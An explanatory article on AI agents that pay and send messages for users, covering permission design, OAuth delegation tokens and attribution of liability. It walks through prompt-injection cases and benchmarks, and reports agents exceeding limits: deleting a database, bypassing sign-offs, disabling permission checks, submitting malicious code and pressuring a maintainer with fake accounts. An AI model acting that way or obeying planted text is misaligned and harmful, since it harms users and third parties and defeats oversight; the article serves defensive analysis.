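# AI agents that send messages and make payments for a user: permission, attribution and liability

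## From reading data to acting for a user

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, a web browser or a payment service. People use agents to answer messages, book travel, buy goods and move money in their own names. The older security worry about software with access to personal data was that the data would leak. An agent brings the different risk that, acting with valid permission, it could do something the person did not want and that binds or harms somebody. Whether the person must honour the purchase or promise depends partly on how the permission worked and what records exist, and partly on the law of agency, contract and payments.

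### What an agent does

Ordinary software performs the operation its user selects. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues say that agents bring a new division of labour, in which the human sets the ends and the system picks the means. Their example is a request to book a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and to move a dentist's appointment if it clashes. The request leaves the agent to choose the airline and the website, and to decide what to write to the dentist.

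The AI model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields. For a flight search, the fields might be the destination, the dates and a maximum price. Conventional software runs the request with the user's credentials and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes another call or stops. Many calls only fetch information, but others pay, send, delete or accept something. Calls of the second kind are delegated actions, which are acts that change something in the world and that an agent performs with a user's permission. A call that buys a flight has much the same form as a call that searches for one.

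An agent also differs from a search engine, which indexes public pages and returns links. With the user's authorisation, an agent can read, fill in forms and draft messages inside the user's accounts. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes this authority as derivative. The agent has no claim of its own on the airline or the mail system, and relies on the user's right to do the same thing by hand.

How much an agent does alone depends on its settings. The same model can draft an email and wait, or send it and report afterwards. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as the amount of work a system completes between points of human involvement.

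### Agents on the market in late 2026

Meta announced a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* that Muse could shop, send emails and plan trips for its users. Later that month, CBS News reported in *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* that it was at the top of the App Store. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, agents that keep working after the user has left. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, a dot runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser and connects to over 4,000 apps through plugins.

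On 13 November OpenAI began to roll out ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay. Pogorelec (2026) describes the process in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. The user registers a card once. For each order, the user checks the goods, the price and the card to be used, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the user's real card is charged. So far only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible cards can use the wallet, a fraction of the 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users reported in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

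Muse, which reached the UK in November, also needs the shopper's approval for each purchase, even if they have saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). The article describes connecting a shop, letting the agent read an inbox and authorising a purchase as separate permissions. OpenAI expects to move from approval at every checkout to approval in advance, within limits on spending, category or time, according to a company statement quoted in Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

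Some shops do not want AI agents buying from them. Amazon moved to block Muse almost immediately, as Steele notes, although it has its own buying agent, Buy For Me. That agent sends a customer's payment and shipping details to other merchants, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*.

### Maya's trip and the parties to it

Maya, an invented user, has a client in Lisbon. She asks her agent to book a refundable flight there for at most $600 and to tell the client that she arrives on Tuesday. The agent can browse the web, read and send mail from her account, and pay with her card.

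Maya is the user. Under the law of agency, which governs one person acting for another, she would be the principal, though Cheong and colleagues point out that in most current settings the software is not legally an agent. The company that offers her the agent is the provider. It may rely on a firm that trained the model, another that hosts it and several that supply tools, and Maya has no contract with most of them.

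The airline's website, the bank and the mail system are receiving services, the places where the agent acts. The client is an outsider, someone affected by the act who gave no permission and may never learn that an agent was involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but the people affected rarely received notice, a reference number for the action or a way to challenge it.

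Maya's request can go wrong in several ways:

- Failure A: while comparing fares, the agent opens a web page containing text that someone planted to redirect it (a technique called prompt injection), and it pays a fraudulent seller $580.
- Failure B: the agent misreads Maya and buys a $540 non-refundable ticket for the wrong week.
- Failure C: the agent's email to the client gives Tuesday as the arrival day and also promises a 10% discount, which Maya never authorised.

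Failure A involves a criminal. In Failure B, nobody acted dishonestly, and the airline sold the ticket that the agent ordered. In Failure C, no money has moved, but the client now has a written promise from Maya's address and may plan around it. Cheong and colleagues highlight that agents' emails and sign-ups create commitments that other people rely on.

### A leak and an action compared

If the agent had instead copied Maya's itinerary and card details to a stranger and done nothing else, it would have caused a data leak, and the people dealing with it would have had different tasks.

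| | Data leak | Delegated action |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Disclosure: someone learns what they should not know | A changed state of affairs: money has gone, a ticket exists, a promise stands |
| Question to settle | Who saw what? | Whose act was it, and was it allowed? |
| Useful evidence | Logs of which records went to whom | The user's instruction, the tool call, any approval |
| Limits set beforehand | Which data the software can reach | What the agent may do, with whom and for how much |
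| Remedies afterwards | Notice to the people affected, deletion of copies | Reversal of the act, compensation for the loss |

An action that an agent takes for Maya can immediately change her bank balance and her obligations, and it may be complete before she hears of it. A leak has no such effect, at least until somebody uses the information. Wang and colleagues contrast incidents that differ in this respect. In February 2023 a journalist spent two hours with a Microsoft chatbot that repeatedly told him it loved him, and he could have closed the window at any time. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database, and the founder found out only after it was gone. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, used an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours,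 affecting people who had never dealt with the agent.

Those cases come from a set of 695 that Wang and colleagues drew from two public repositories of reported incidents. The set is good evidence of the kinds of failure that occur, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they occur, because nobody counts successful tasks or unreported failures.

Leaks and actions also differ in who loses when the result is undone. When a company deletes leaked records, no honest party loses anything. But undoing the agent's actions for Maya would take something from the airline in Failure B, which sold a seat in good faith, and from the client in Failure C, which may already have budgeted for the lower price. Who bears the loss therefore depends largely on attribution, the decision about which person or system an action counts as coming from. If the ticket purchase counts as Maya's, she bears the $540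 by default; otherwise, the airline, the bank or the provider may have to absorb it.

Remedies designed for data leaks do little to help Maya. Prompt notice lets her write to the client sooner, but it does not release her from the promise. Deleting the email from her sent folder does not remove the client's copy.

A single product can create both problems. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) warns that sharing account credentials with outside assistants can expose sensitive information, and that the assistants' actions may result in unintended purchases, account changes or use of frequent-flyer miles. The notice also raises a problem that doesn't arise with data leaks. At check-in, a human must acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. If an agent ticks that box, the requirement is not met, even if the bags contain none.

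### Why a permission check can pass when the action is wrong

A permission check is a comparison that software makes before it runs a tool call. It typically tests whether the credential is valid, the tool is on the permitted list, and values such as the price fall within set limits. Suppose Maya's agent may pay up to $600 and may email the client. The $580 payment in Failure A and the $540 ticket in Failure B both pass. The email in Failure C also passes because it goes from the right account to the right address.

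*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes permissions from grants. A permission is a specific operation that a policy allows. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to an agent for a task, under stated conditions. Maya's grant covered a refundable flight in the right week and a message about her arrival. The software's permissions covered any payment up to $600 and any message to the client, so they allowed all the failures even though her grant did not.

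More detailed permissions would help with some of these failures more than others. A list of approved sellers would stop the fraud but would also block honest sellers that Maya has never used. A rule that the ticket must be refundable would block the purchase in Failure B if the airline's system reports refundability in a form the check can read. A rule on dates helps only if its dates are correct. If the agent writes the rule from Maya's request, it may include its own misreading and then comply with it. The discount is the hardest to catch because the promise is written in ordinary prose and the tool call has no field for it.

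A finished task also does not prove that the agent stayed within its authority because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, different routes to the same goal can use different services and have different effects. In Failure C, for example, the client does learn that Maya arrives on Tuesday. Delay can also leave the agent with permission to send a statement that is no longer true, for example if Maya's arrival moves to Wednesday while the email waits in a queue.

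Organisations face this problem too. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes attackers who, without breaking into an organisation's agent, manipulate the material that prompts it to act or exploit permissions broader than the task needs. The outcome is formally authorised but defeats the organisation's intent. Permission checks still limit the damage. Without the $600 ceiling, the seller in Failure A could have taken far more.

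### How read access leads to action

The risk an agent poses depends on the combination of things it can do. *Accountable partial understanding* notes that an agent that can only summarise code poses a different risk from one that can alter it, and one response is to limit agents to reading. But when an agent can also act, what it reads can affect what it does, because that text becomes part of the input from which the model writes its next tool call. Failure A began when the agent opened a web page, which requires only read access, and ended with a payment because the agent also had a means to pay.

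Software that can read Maya's inbox and use a browser may also be able to enter accounts she never connected to it, because many websites send password-reset links and one-time login codes by email. Some links, such as those that confirm a subscription, take effect as soon as a browser opens them. A service can let software read an account without acting on it, as banks do when they let outside software see an account but not make transactions. However, the service can't control what the software does elsewhere with the information.

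Zhou and Zhang treat passing data on as needing its own authorisation, because permission to open a document need not include permission to send it to anyone, even to an outside service that processes it for the same task. Agents do not reliably keep to that limit. Shapira and colleagues (2026), whose results Cheong and colleagues recount, documented agents that disclosed 124 emails containing details such as Social Security numbers and medical records after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent. They also documented agents that followed hostile instructions in a document that outsiders could edit, then removed users and sent unauthorised emails. Both the leaks and actions such as removing users started with text that the agents read. Barring Maya's agent from unfamiliar websites would have prevented Failure A, but it would also have prevented much of the fare search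 that she had asked for.

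## How an agent with valid permission comes to do the wrong thing

An agent can misuse valid permission in three ways. Someone else's text can hijack it, as in Failure A. It can misread what its user asked for, as in Failure B. Or it can understand the request but carry it out in a way the user would have refused.

Failure C could have any of these causes. The client's last email might have contained hidden text telling the agent to offer a discount. The agent might have mistaken an old message, in which Maya considered a discount for somebody else, for her current offer. Or the model might have added the discount to get the client to keep Tuesday free. The same sentence would be sent from the same account in each case, so the email does not reveal the cause. A filter for hostile text would help only with the first cause, and a clearer request from Maya would help mainly with the second.

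### The confused deputy

This kind of hijacking is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its home directory, a system directory that held the company's billing records. Hardy's colleagues had given it permission to write files there so that it could save the statistics. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file named it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

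The compiler used its own right to alter the billing file for a customer who had no such right. Hardy attributes the problem to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had one authority from its licence and another from the customer who ran it, with no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. A program is a confused deputy when someone induces it to use legitimate authority that it has and they lack.

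In Failure A, the agent is the deputy, and it has Maya's permission to spend up to $600. The fraudulent seller cannot use her card but can put text on a web page. Once the agent reads the page, the model writes a tool call that uses Maya's authority to pay the payee the seller chose. The call passes the permission check, much as the compiler's write passed the operating system's check.

The agent is easier to exploit than the compiler was. Hardy's customer typed a file name into a field intended for file names, and the compiler treated it only as a file name. A model receives Maya's request, the list of fares and the planted text as one sequence of words, with no reliable way to separate what it should obey from what it should only read. More people can also attack an agent, because anyone who can publish a page or send an email can put text in front of it, whereas only Tymshare's customers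 could run the compiler.

Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became unsafe later, when his colleagues added the licence. The same can happen to an agent that summarises web pages. If its provider connects it to a payment card, a page that could once only spoil a summary can now cause a purchase, even though the summarising software has not changed.

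Tymshare first tried to fix this by letting the compiler "switch hats", which meant declaring before each write whether it was using its own licence or the customer's authority. A similar fix would be unreliable for Maya's agent, because the model would have to declare whether each payment served her request or the web page, and the planted text has misled the model.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and authorise its use. The customer gives the compiler a capability for an output file but has none for the billing records, and so cannot direct the compiler to them. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by a software-security company, recommends capabilities for AI agents. If Maya's agent held a payment credential that worked only with one named airline, the $580 payment would fail. But Maya asked the agent to find the airline, so someone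 would have to issue the credential after the search, when the agent may already have read the hostile page.

### From EchoLeak to the Binance theft

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a typical example of prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in an email. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and forwards private messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

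The best-known case of 2025 was EchoLeak, a data-leaking flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. An outsider could send the worker an email with planted instructions. When the worker later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential material, then write an answer containing an image address with some of the material embedded in it. The worker's software would fetch the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker without the worker clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

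EchoLeak did not require Copilot to have a tool for sending mail or making payments. When an agent does have such tools, an attacker can plant text to get the agent to use them, as Shapira and colleagues did in their experiments.

In October 2026 an AI tool played a part in the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters report on the exchange's own findings, sets out the sequence:

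- In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the device, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
- In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a job at a fictitious company.
- On 20 October, the attacker used the compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems.
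- On 29 October, the attacker used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a script that started the theft. More than 233 million units of the currency XRP left five wallets in four minutes.

The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejects the accusation.

Ori Segal, whose company Cybore makes a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, argued that only the step on 20 October was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he said the novelty was that Binance had AI, "not that the attacker had AI". The rest relied on established methods: poisoned software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Segal said security experts have often asked what hackers could do with AI models, but much less often what hackers could do with the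 AI tools companies already use.

The sequence supports Segal on the other steps. It does not show that the attacker needed the AI tool, since someone who already controlled an engineer's computer may have had other ways to reach the developers. It also does not show how the attacker misused the tool. The attacker could have planted text for the tool to read or typed requests from the engineer's machine. If the requests were typed, the tool received them through its proper channel from what looked like a valid user, and a filter for prompt injection would have had nothing to detect. In either case, the tool was a confused deputy if it had access that the attacker lacked.

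### How often agents carry out planted instructions

Researchers began to measure the problem systematically in 2024, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes how the tests developed. InjecAgent (2024) paired harmless user tasks with hostile content. AgentDojo (2024) had agents carry out realistic tasks on untrusted data, to test whether a defence stopped attacks and whether the agent still did its job. It started with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. WASP (2025) placed attacks in realistic web sessions and distinguished partial progress towards the attacker's goal from full completion. The distinction matters for Maya because she loses no money if her agent opens the fraudulent seller's checkout page and then stops.

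Developers now publish how often attacks succeed against their own models. Anthropic's 2026 results vary widely with the setting and the number of attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported those for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
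|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | up to 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | up to 15 | 2.0% |
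| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | not stated | 0% |

Repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal in the graphical interface, where the model operates a computer through its screen, but less than simple arithmetic would suggest. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.178)^10, or about 86%. The measured figure was still below 79% after 200 attempts. Evidently, attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios but failed every time in about a fifth of them.

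Anthropic listed resistance to prompt injection among the areas where Opus 5 had improved most over Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which is a strong result, but a sample of that size is statistically consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

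In September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. The tests measured the product that users receive, in which the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead when a filter blocks a request. They therefore do not measure how well Fable 5.1 resists injection on its own.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one such test. Gray Swan collected 85 records of coding and personal agents at work, each with a point where an outsider could plausibly insert text of any length. Shade, an AI attacker trained on techniques that include real attacks, writes the text. The test then replays the record from that point with the model under examination. The attack counts as successful if the model does what the attacker wanted.

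Each objective must be achievable in a single model turn, so the test can cover one fraudulent payment but not a scheme that unfolds over several exchanges. The report also urges caution in comparing models. Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so it may be less effective against other models and make them look safer than they are. A model may also behave oddly when continuing a record that a different model began.

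Although one developer's models have improved, *INFUSE* (2026) found that greater capability did not by itself make agents robust to attack. It tested 19 models on 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios, in 41,824 attack runs, and a substantial fraction of the attacks compromised the agent's behaviour. Agents rarely refused the planted instructions openly, so a user would seldom learn from the agent that a page was hostile. Filters designed to catch unsafe chat messages did poorly on text planted in an agent's surroundings. Strengthening the agent's instructions was the most effective single defence, but its effect on the agent's usefulness varied from model to model.

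These rates apply only once a skilled attacker has placed text where the agent will read it. They don't measure how often that happens, so they aren't Maya's chance of losing money on an ordinary trip. But even a rate that looks negligible to one user can make an attack worthwhile for someone who reaches thousands of agents with the same page and needs only a few of them to pay.

### Errors without an attacker

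Failure B can happen without any hostile text. Maya's request leaves out details, and the agent fills them in. Zhou and Zhang connect this to an older problem in software engineering: what people want from a system may be incomplete, may change, and may be hard to put into words before the system is used in its real environment. Maya may not have considered whether a fare refunded only in vouchers counts as refundable until her agent finds one.

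In an early test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gave agents customer-service tasks at a simulated shop and a simulated airline, where they exchanged goods and changed bookings for customers played by another model. The test compared the final database with the state it should have reached, so an agreeable conversation that produced the wrong booking counted as a failure. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. Its chance of completing the same shop task correctly in all eight trials was below 25%, so seeing it succeed once gave a user little assurance that it would handle the next purchase correctly.

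Some poor purchases satisfy every condition the user set. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If Maya's agent bought the first refundable fare it was offered, at $600, without waiting for a $400 one, it would follow her instructions but serve her badly.

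Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the rates describe older models. Anthropic reports large gains for its September model in computer use and long professional tasks. It also found the model less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished. These comparisons with earlier models do not measure how often an agent buys the wrong thing. Task-completion scores do not measure this either, because stopping to ask about the date and buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week count equally as failures.

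### Means the user would refuse

Suppose the only flight under $600 requires a corporate login. Maya's agent finds her employer's password in her inbox and uses it to get the fare. The agent has understood the request, no one has deceived it, and the ticket is the one she wanted, but Maya would have said no if it had asked to use the password.

The closest evidence from everyday use comes from Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company. In rare cases the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored, but the share of tasks affected could be higher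 because a long task can involve many completions.

Agents have misbehaved more seriously in security tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

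A misunderstanding does not fully explain the model's behavior. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked as often as before. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

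Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents in which the cause is less clear. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. An evaluator had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models misjudged their situation partly because a person had given them false information. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no further case of similar severity. These figures do not give a usable failure rate, because the search covered many kinds of activity in which a model had no chance to reach an outside system.

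In all these security tests, the model's task was to break in, and it ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic normally adds. The tests show that a model pursuing a goal can go beyond its instructions, but not how often an agent buying flights would do so. Amazon's Kiro agent went beyond its instructions in ordinary work when it got past a two-person sign-off while fixing a bug.

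### Separating instructions from data

One answer to prompt injection is to arrange the software so that outside text cannot give orders, whether or not a model would have obeyed them. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proposed a system of this kind, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Applied to Maya's request, it would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads Maya's request but no web pages or emails. It writes a short program: search for flights to Lisbon, extract the details, choose the cheapest refundable fare up to $600, pay, and write to the client.
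2. A second model reads the outside text. It has no tools. It can only fill in values that the program asks for, such as a price, a date or the name of a seller.
3. Conventional software runs the program and labels each value with its source. The $600 limit carries a label for Maya's request, and the seller's name carries one for the web page. A value calculated from several others inherits all their labels.
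4. Before a tool call takes effect, the software checks the labels against rules that someone wrote in advance. One rule might allow payments only to sellers whose identity comes from Maya or from a source she trusts. If a payment breaks the rule, the software blocks it or asks her.

The planted text in Failure A can no longer add a step, because the planning model finished the program without seeing it, but the text can still corrupt a value. The page might cause the reading model to return a refundable $580 fare from the fraudulent seller, and the program might then select that fare. The payment stops only at the fourth step, because the payee's name is labeled as coming from an unknown web page.

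Protection against Failure A therefore depends on a good rule about payees. Under a strict rule, Maya would be asked about every airline she had not used before. A trusted source, such as a directory of licensed airlines, could reduce these questions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that serves as evidence from a role that confers authority. By that distinction, the directory could confirm who the seller is but would have no power to approve the purchase.

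With this protection, the agent completes fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads are especially difficult. If Maya asks her agent to do whatever the client requests in her latest email, the planning model has to write the program before the agent has read the email.

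Later systems are meant to recover some of that flexibility. DRIFT, one of the designs that Zhou and Zhang survey, sets out an expected sequence of tool calls with limits on their values, and can revise both during the task. ToolFence checks where sensitive values come from and whether calls stay within a budget. If a plan can change after the agent has read outside text, the system needs to keep that text from controlling the change. Systems that track the flow of information also rely on accurate labels, and a label that wrongly marked the seller's name as trusted would let the payment through.

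CaMeL does not help with Failure B because the error arises in the planning model, which CaMeL trusts. The model misreads Maya's request and writes the wrong week into the program. The date is labelled as coming from her request and the payee is a genuine airline, so every check passes and the software buys the $540 ticket. CaMeL also would not stop the planning model from including her employer's login in the plan without being asked, although fixing the plan in advance leaves an agent less room to improvise when it meets an obstacle. To catch the wrong week, the system would have to compare the date with something outside the plan, such as Maya's calendar, or ask her before paying.

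## How a user grants permission, and how far it reaches

Maya's agent can send mail or buy a ticket only if the mail system and the payment service accept its requests. The crudest way to arrange this is to give the agent her passwords. It can then do whatever she can do in each account, including reading years of old mail and changing the password. To withdraw permission, she has to set a new password, which also locks out any other software that relied on the old one.

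An agent working in a browser where Maya has already logged in has nearly the same reach. The website identifies her by a cookie, a small piece of data it stored in the browser when she signed in, and treats every click sent with that cookie as hers. Some sites require the password again before a sensitive change, but usually not before sending an email. In both arrangements the agent impersonates Maya by using her credentials, so the receiving service attributes its actions to her.

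Giving the agent a card number has a similar weakness. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a traveller who puts card details into the agent's instructions and tells it to keep to a budget. The agent then stays within the budget only if the model obeys the instruction and no attacker redirects it. The paper recommends that the traveller instead authorise the agent on particular booking services, which store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit.

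### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets software work in someone's account without the password. A calendar app, for example, can use it to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. For Maya's mail, a grant goes through these steps:

1. The agent's app sends Maya's browser to an authorisation server, the system that issues credentials for her mail service. The request identifies the app and lists the scopes it wants, which are labels for kinds of access such as "read mail" and "send mail".
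2. Maya signs in on the server's own page, so the app never receives her password. A consent screen shows the app's name and the scopes, and she accepts or refuses.
3. If she accepts, the server sends her browser back to the app with a short-lived code that works only once.
4. The app exchanges the code for an access token, a digital credential that carries the approved scopes and an expiry time, often an hour away.
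5. The app attaches the token to each request that the agent makes. The mail service checks that the token is genuine and current, and that its scopes cover the request.
6. Once the token expires, the mail service refuses it.

The agent can now send mail but can't change Maya's password, and she can withdraw the grant without affecting her other apps. But many access tokens work for anyone who holds them. MiniScope, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, therefore keeps reusable credentials in separate software that the agent can't read.

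A user's permission can outlast an access token that expires after an hour. OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was away, so the server can also issue a refresh token, which the app uses to obtain new access tokens without another consent screen. Maya might accept once in March and still be giving access in October. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026) proposes that the server send the app the expiry dates of the refresh token and the user's authorisation. An agent's software could then check before a week-long job whether its permission will last. The proposal is with the OAuth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards.

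### What "send mail" leaves out

Maya wanted her agent to write only to this client and only about her arrival. The scope "send mail" covers any recipient and any wording. The mail service could define a narrower scope for each recipient, but it would need a label for everyone she might write to.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, address this limitation. Their standard, RFC 9396, notes that a scope can express read access to a profile but not a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. It lets the app send a structured description of what it wants. For a flight, the description might look like this:

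```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "540.00" },
  "creditorName": "Airline X"
}
```

The authorisation server uses these details to ask for Maya's consent, and then both the server and the payment service enforce them. Each service defines its own types and fields, and the authorisation server must refuse a request that contains a field it doesn't recognise. So the agent's app can't add "refundable" to a payment request unless the payment service has defined that field, and a bank has little reason to know a fare's conditions.

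The way the app groups its requests also affects what the user permits, because every action listed in a description applies to every type of data listed there. If one description lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", a user who accepts it allows the app to read and write both. An app that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two descriptions.

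A mail service could use this standard to define a "recipient" field, and software could then compare each outgoing address with the client's. A field like this couldn't express the limit "only about arrival times", but the service could restrict the agent to a fixed sentence with blanks for the day and time. That restriction would have kept the discount out of the email in Failure C, but it would also prevent the agent from answering the client's questions.

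A limit can also disappear after Maya has approved it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records both limits correctly, then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The credential is valid, so the mail service would deliver the summary to anyone. To prevent this, either the mail service has to receive the limits or other software has to enforce them before the request reaches it.

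Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a relation between sets. In simplified form, let P be the actions that the user approved and E the actions that the credentials and checks let through, both described in the same terms. The limits survive only if

E ⊆ P,

which means that every action the system lets through is one the user approved. A message to Bob is in E but not in P, so the example fails the test. A system that blocks some approved actions still passes, at the cost of useful work. Software can check the relation automatically only if P and the effects of each tool are written in a suitably restricted formal language, and only if the agent has no route around the checks.

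### Tokens that name the agent

An ordinary access token need not show that an AI agent is involved. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, define a way to trade one token for another and to record who is acting for whom. A simplified token for Maya's agent could contain:

```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" },
  "aud": "mail-service",
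  "scope": "mail.send",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The first "sub", short for subject, identifies Maya as the person whose rights the token carries. The "act" field identifies her agent as the actor. The "aud" field gives the service that should accept the token, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970.

The "act" field makes the token one of delegation by identifying the agent as a separate actor working for Maya. If the field were missing, the mail service would see only Maya, which would amount to impersonation. To request a delegation token, the app submits one token for Maya and another for the agent. If it submits only Maya's, it can only get an impersonation token. Even if it submits both, the authorisation server's policy may allow it to issue a token that doesn't name the agent.

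Naming the agent in a token does not limit what the agent may do. Jones and colleagues point out that an impersonation token can be limited in scope, in time or to a single use, while a delegation token can carry very broad rights. The token above still lets the agent send mail to anyone. Naming the agent does let the mail service apply special rules to agents, such as a daily limit on messages, and it helps establish later who sent what.

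### Proposals for AI agents

Token exchange usually happens between servers, where Maya does not see it. Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed a version in which she approves a specific agent. The app includes the agent's identifier in its first request, and the consent screen shows the app, the agent and the scopes. To exchange its code for an access token, the app must also present the agent's credential. The server refuses the exchange unless Maya approved that agent. The token names the user, the app and the agent, and in Senarath's example it lasts an hour.

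This would stop an app from getting Maya's consent for one agent and passing the token to another. But the server compares only identifiers, so a provider could change an agent's model or instructions, keep the same identifier, and still pass the check. The draft's wording on consent is also weaker than its purpose, because its detailed rules say only that the server may display a consent screen.

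*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) never became a standard. Its last version, published on 25 August 2025, renamed the main fields and let a service ask for consent when an agent first tries to gain access. The IETF makes standards from working documents called Internet-Drafts, which lapse after six months unless someone revises them. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* lapsed on 26 February 2026, and a similar proposal, *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), lapsed two months later.

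*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, describes how to apply existing standards to agents without defining a new protocol. An IETF working group on identities for software adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version in September 2026.

Engineers disagree about how much is missing from the existing standards, as three drafts show. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) covers identifying the agent, obtaining consent and narrowing the agent's authority without adding any token fields. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that the current standards supply the parts but no consistent way to represent an agent across different kinds of token. If so, Maya's mail service and her airline could both follow the standards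 and still be unable to read each other's record of who was acting. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several proposed extensions, including one for evidence of the user's consent.

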